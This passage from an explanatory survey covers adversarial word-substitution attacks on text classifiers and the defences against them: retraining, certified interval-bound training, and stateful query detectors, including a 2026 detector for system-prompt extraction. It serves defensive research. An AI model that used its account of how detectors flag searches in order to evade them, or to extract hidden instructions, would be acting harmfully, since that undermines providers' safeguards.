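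The program may have used a different scale from the published formula. Software for CLIP often multiplies similarities by 100, which would make the two fitness values 3.7 and 2.7. The better likeness would then take over more than 99% of the population. Chance is another possible explanation. At eight pictures per prompt, 50 pictures could come from as few as seven related prompts, and one search might have settled on clear pictures and the other on obscure ones. The reported ± values don't rule this out, because they don't measure how much the rating would vary between repeated searches.

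Even the average rating of 8.1 doesn't establish what share of the pictures are valid. Forty pictures rated 9.5 and ten rated 2.5 would also average 8.1, although a fifth of them would be poor likenesses. That mixture is possible if the ± 0.6 measures disagreement between volunteers, but not if it measures the spread between pictures. Asking people to name the animal without telling them the prompt would measure the share of valid pictures directly. Including plain Midjourney pictures in the same test would provide a baseline like the one Zang and colleagues had for text.

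### Retraining on the texts found

Alzantot and colleagues tried adversarial training by adding 1,000 altered IMDB reviews, with their original labels, to the training data. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly, but the genetic algorithm fooled it on test reviews as easily as before.

Zang and colleagues saw small gains in robustness when they added 692 altered sentences to the SST training set, enlarging it by a tenth, and retrained the BiLSTM. The table shows the resulting change in each attack's success rate, in percentage points.

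| Attack on the retrained model | Trained on genetic algorithm's texts | Trained on PWWS texts | Trained on particle swarm's texts | Trained on particle swarm's valid texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, word vectors | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| PWWS, WordNet | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

For the last column, Zang and colleagues hand-picked 692 texts that had kept their labels, which improved results by 0.4 to 1.6 points over unfiltered particle swarm texts. The gain makes sense because an invalid text trains the model on a wrong label. If 70.5% of the unfiltered texts were valid, as in the human test, readers would reject the labels of about 200 of the 692. Even after training on valid texts only, the particle swarm attack succeeded on 89% of sentences.

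Training on more altered texts doesn't seem to make a model better at resisting attack. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on 9,595 short film reviews plus either 7,382 altered texts from TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version of it. Over five repetitions, neither set significantly changed how well the model resisted attack. The TextFooler texts slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter ones slightly raised it. Morris and colleagues note that their result agrees with that of Alzantot and colleagues but contradicts the improvement reported in the TextFooler paper.

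One reason for the weak results is the number of possible texts. With the word lists that Jia and colleagues used, a typical IMDB review has about 10^31 permitted variants, and training on one of them protects against few of the others. The training texts also come from a search against the old model, and an attacker can search for new errors in the retrained one. Retraining can still help on other tasks, as it did in the prompt-injection experiment by He and colleagues.

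### Guarantees for a fixed word space

Certified training tries to protect a model against every permitted text, including those that no search has found. Jia and colleagues fix the list of substitutes for each word in advance, then use interval bound propagation to calculate limits on how far any combination of them could move the model's output.

Suppose a word can be "dull", "slow" or "tedious", with the vectors (1.0, 2.0), (1.5, 2.0) and (0.8, 2.2). The first number always lies between 0.8 and 1.5, and the second between 2.0 and 2.2. If a simple classifier computes 2 × first + second − 3 and answers "negative" for any result above zero, the result is at least

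2 × 0.8 + 2.0 − 3 = 0.6.

The answer is therefore "negative" for all three words. The limit is slightly below 0.8, the lowest result for a real word, because no word has the vector (0.8, 2.0). In a larger network, the method carries such intervals from one layer to the next. It needs only one set of intervals per position, so it doesn't have to list the 10^31 texts.

Training then minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss,

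where κ sets how much the worst case counts. The intervals start small and grow during training. Jia and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with adding four randomly altered copies of each text. The table gives accuracy after a genetic attack and the share of texts for which the intervals guarantee a correct answer. The IMDB model is a convolutional network, and the SNLI model adds up the word vectors of each sentence.

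| Training | IMDB: after attack | IMDB: guaranteed | SNLI: after attack | SNLI: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| With random copies | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The two IMDB figures for certified training also allow a rare check on the genetic algorithm. The search can miss errors, so accuracy after an attack may overstate the model's robustness, while the guaranteed accuracy may understate it. The two figures differ by only 0.8 points, so the search missed errors on at most 0.8% of the reviews. For the other two models, the guarantees are too loose to show how many errors the search missed. Certification took five seconds for 1,000 reviews, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

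Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. It also took two to four times as long per pass through the data. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, so it doesn't apply to HowNet's longer lists, added words or paraphrases. People also need to check the lists, because if "biggest" is listed as a substitute for "worst", certified training pushes the model to treat them alike.

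*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports guarantees for 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews with a newer method. The IMDB figure is only slightly above the 74.2% from 2019, but the next-best method in the 2022 comparison reached about 69%, so the two experiments probably used different conditions. The paper also explains that interval bounds don't work for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers, until they are too wide to guarantee anything. Current language models are far larger than BERT, so interval bounds are of little use for them.

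### Detecting a search from its queries

A provider can also look for the search itself. The genetic algorithm may send thousands of versions of one review, most of which differ by a few words. Each version may look harmless alone, but the provider can compare it with recent traffic.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an early detector for image classifiers. It turns each incoming picture into a vector and raises an alarm if the average distance to the most similar pictures stored from recent queries is too small. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures, sent in random order, would cause false alarms. *Blacklight* (2020) uses short fingerprints computed from parts of each picture, which makes it practical to search millions of earlier queries for matches.

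Harmless queries can also resemble each other, as when a security camera sends many nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. Once the detector has found a group of similar queries, it examines how the model's confidence changes over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence scores are related. Lee, Fang and Chang expect no such relation between the scores for harmless frames. A genetic algorithm should also produce related scores, since selection tends to raise the probability of the wrong label from one generation to the next.

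In tests with four attacks on image classifiers, the detection rate reached 100%, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless traffic. An earlier detector caught 97% of attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 42%. Even 6% could be too high for a busy service. If 10 of every 10,000 query sequences were attacks, a detector with a 100% detection rate and a 6% false-alarm rate would catch all ten and raise about 600 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The earlier detector would raise about 4,200 false alarms.

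None of the four attacks was a genetic search over words, so the rates for text could be quite different. Businesses often send a language model thousands of requests that begin with the same long instructions, and people who write image prompts often revise them a few words at a time. A detector for text would have to avoid flagging either. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies the general idea to language models with AdvGuard, which looks for relations between queries from someone trying to extract a model's hidden instructions. Those queries follow a different pattern from those of a genetic search, so detecting a genetic search would need its own test, with similar but harmless requests as the control.
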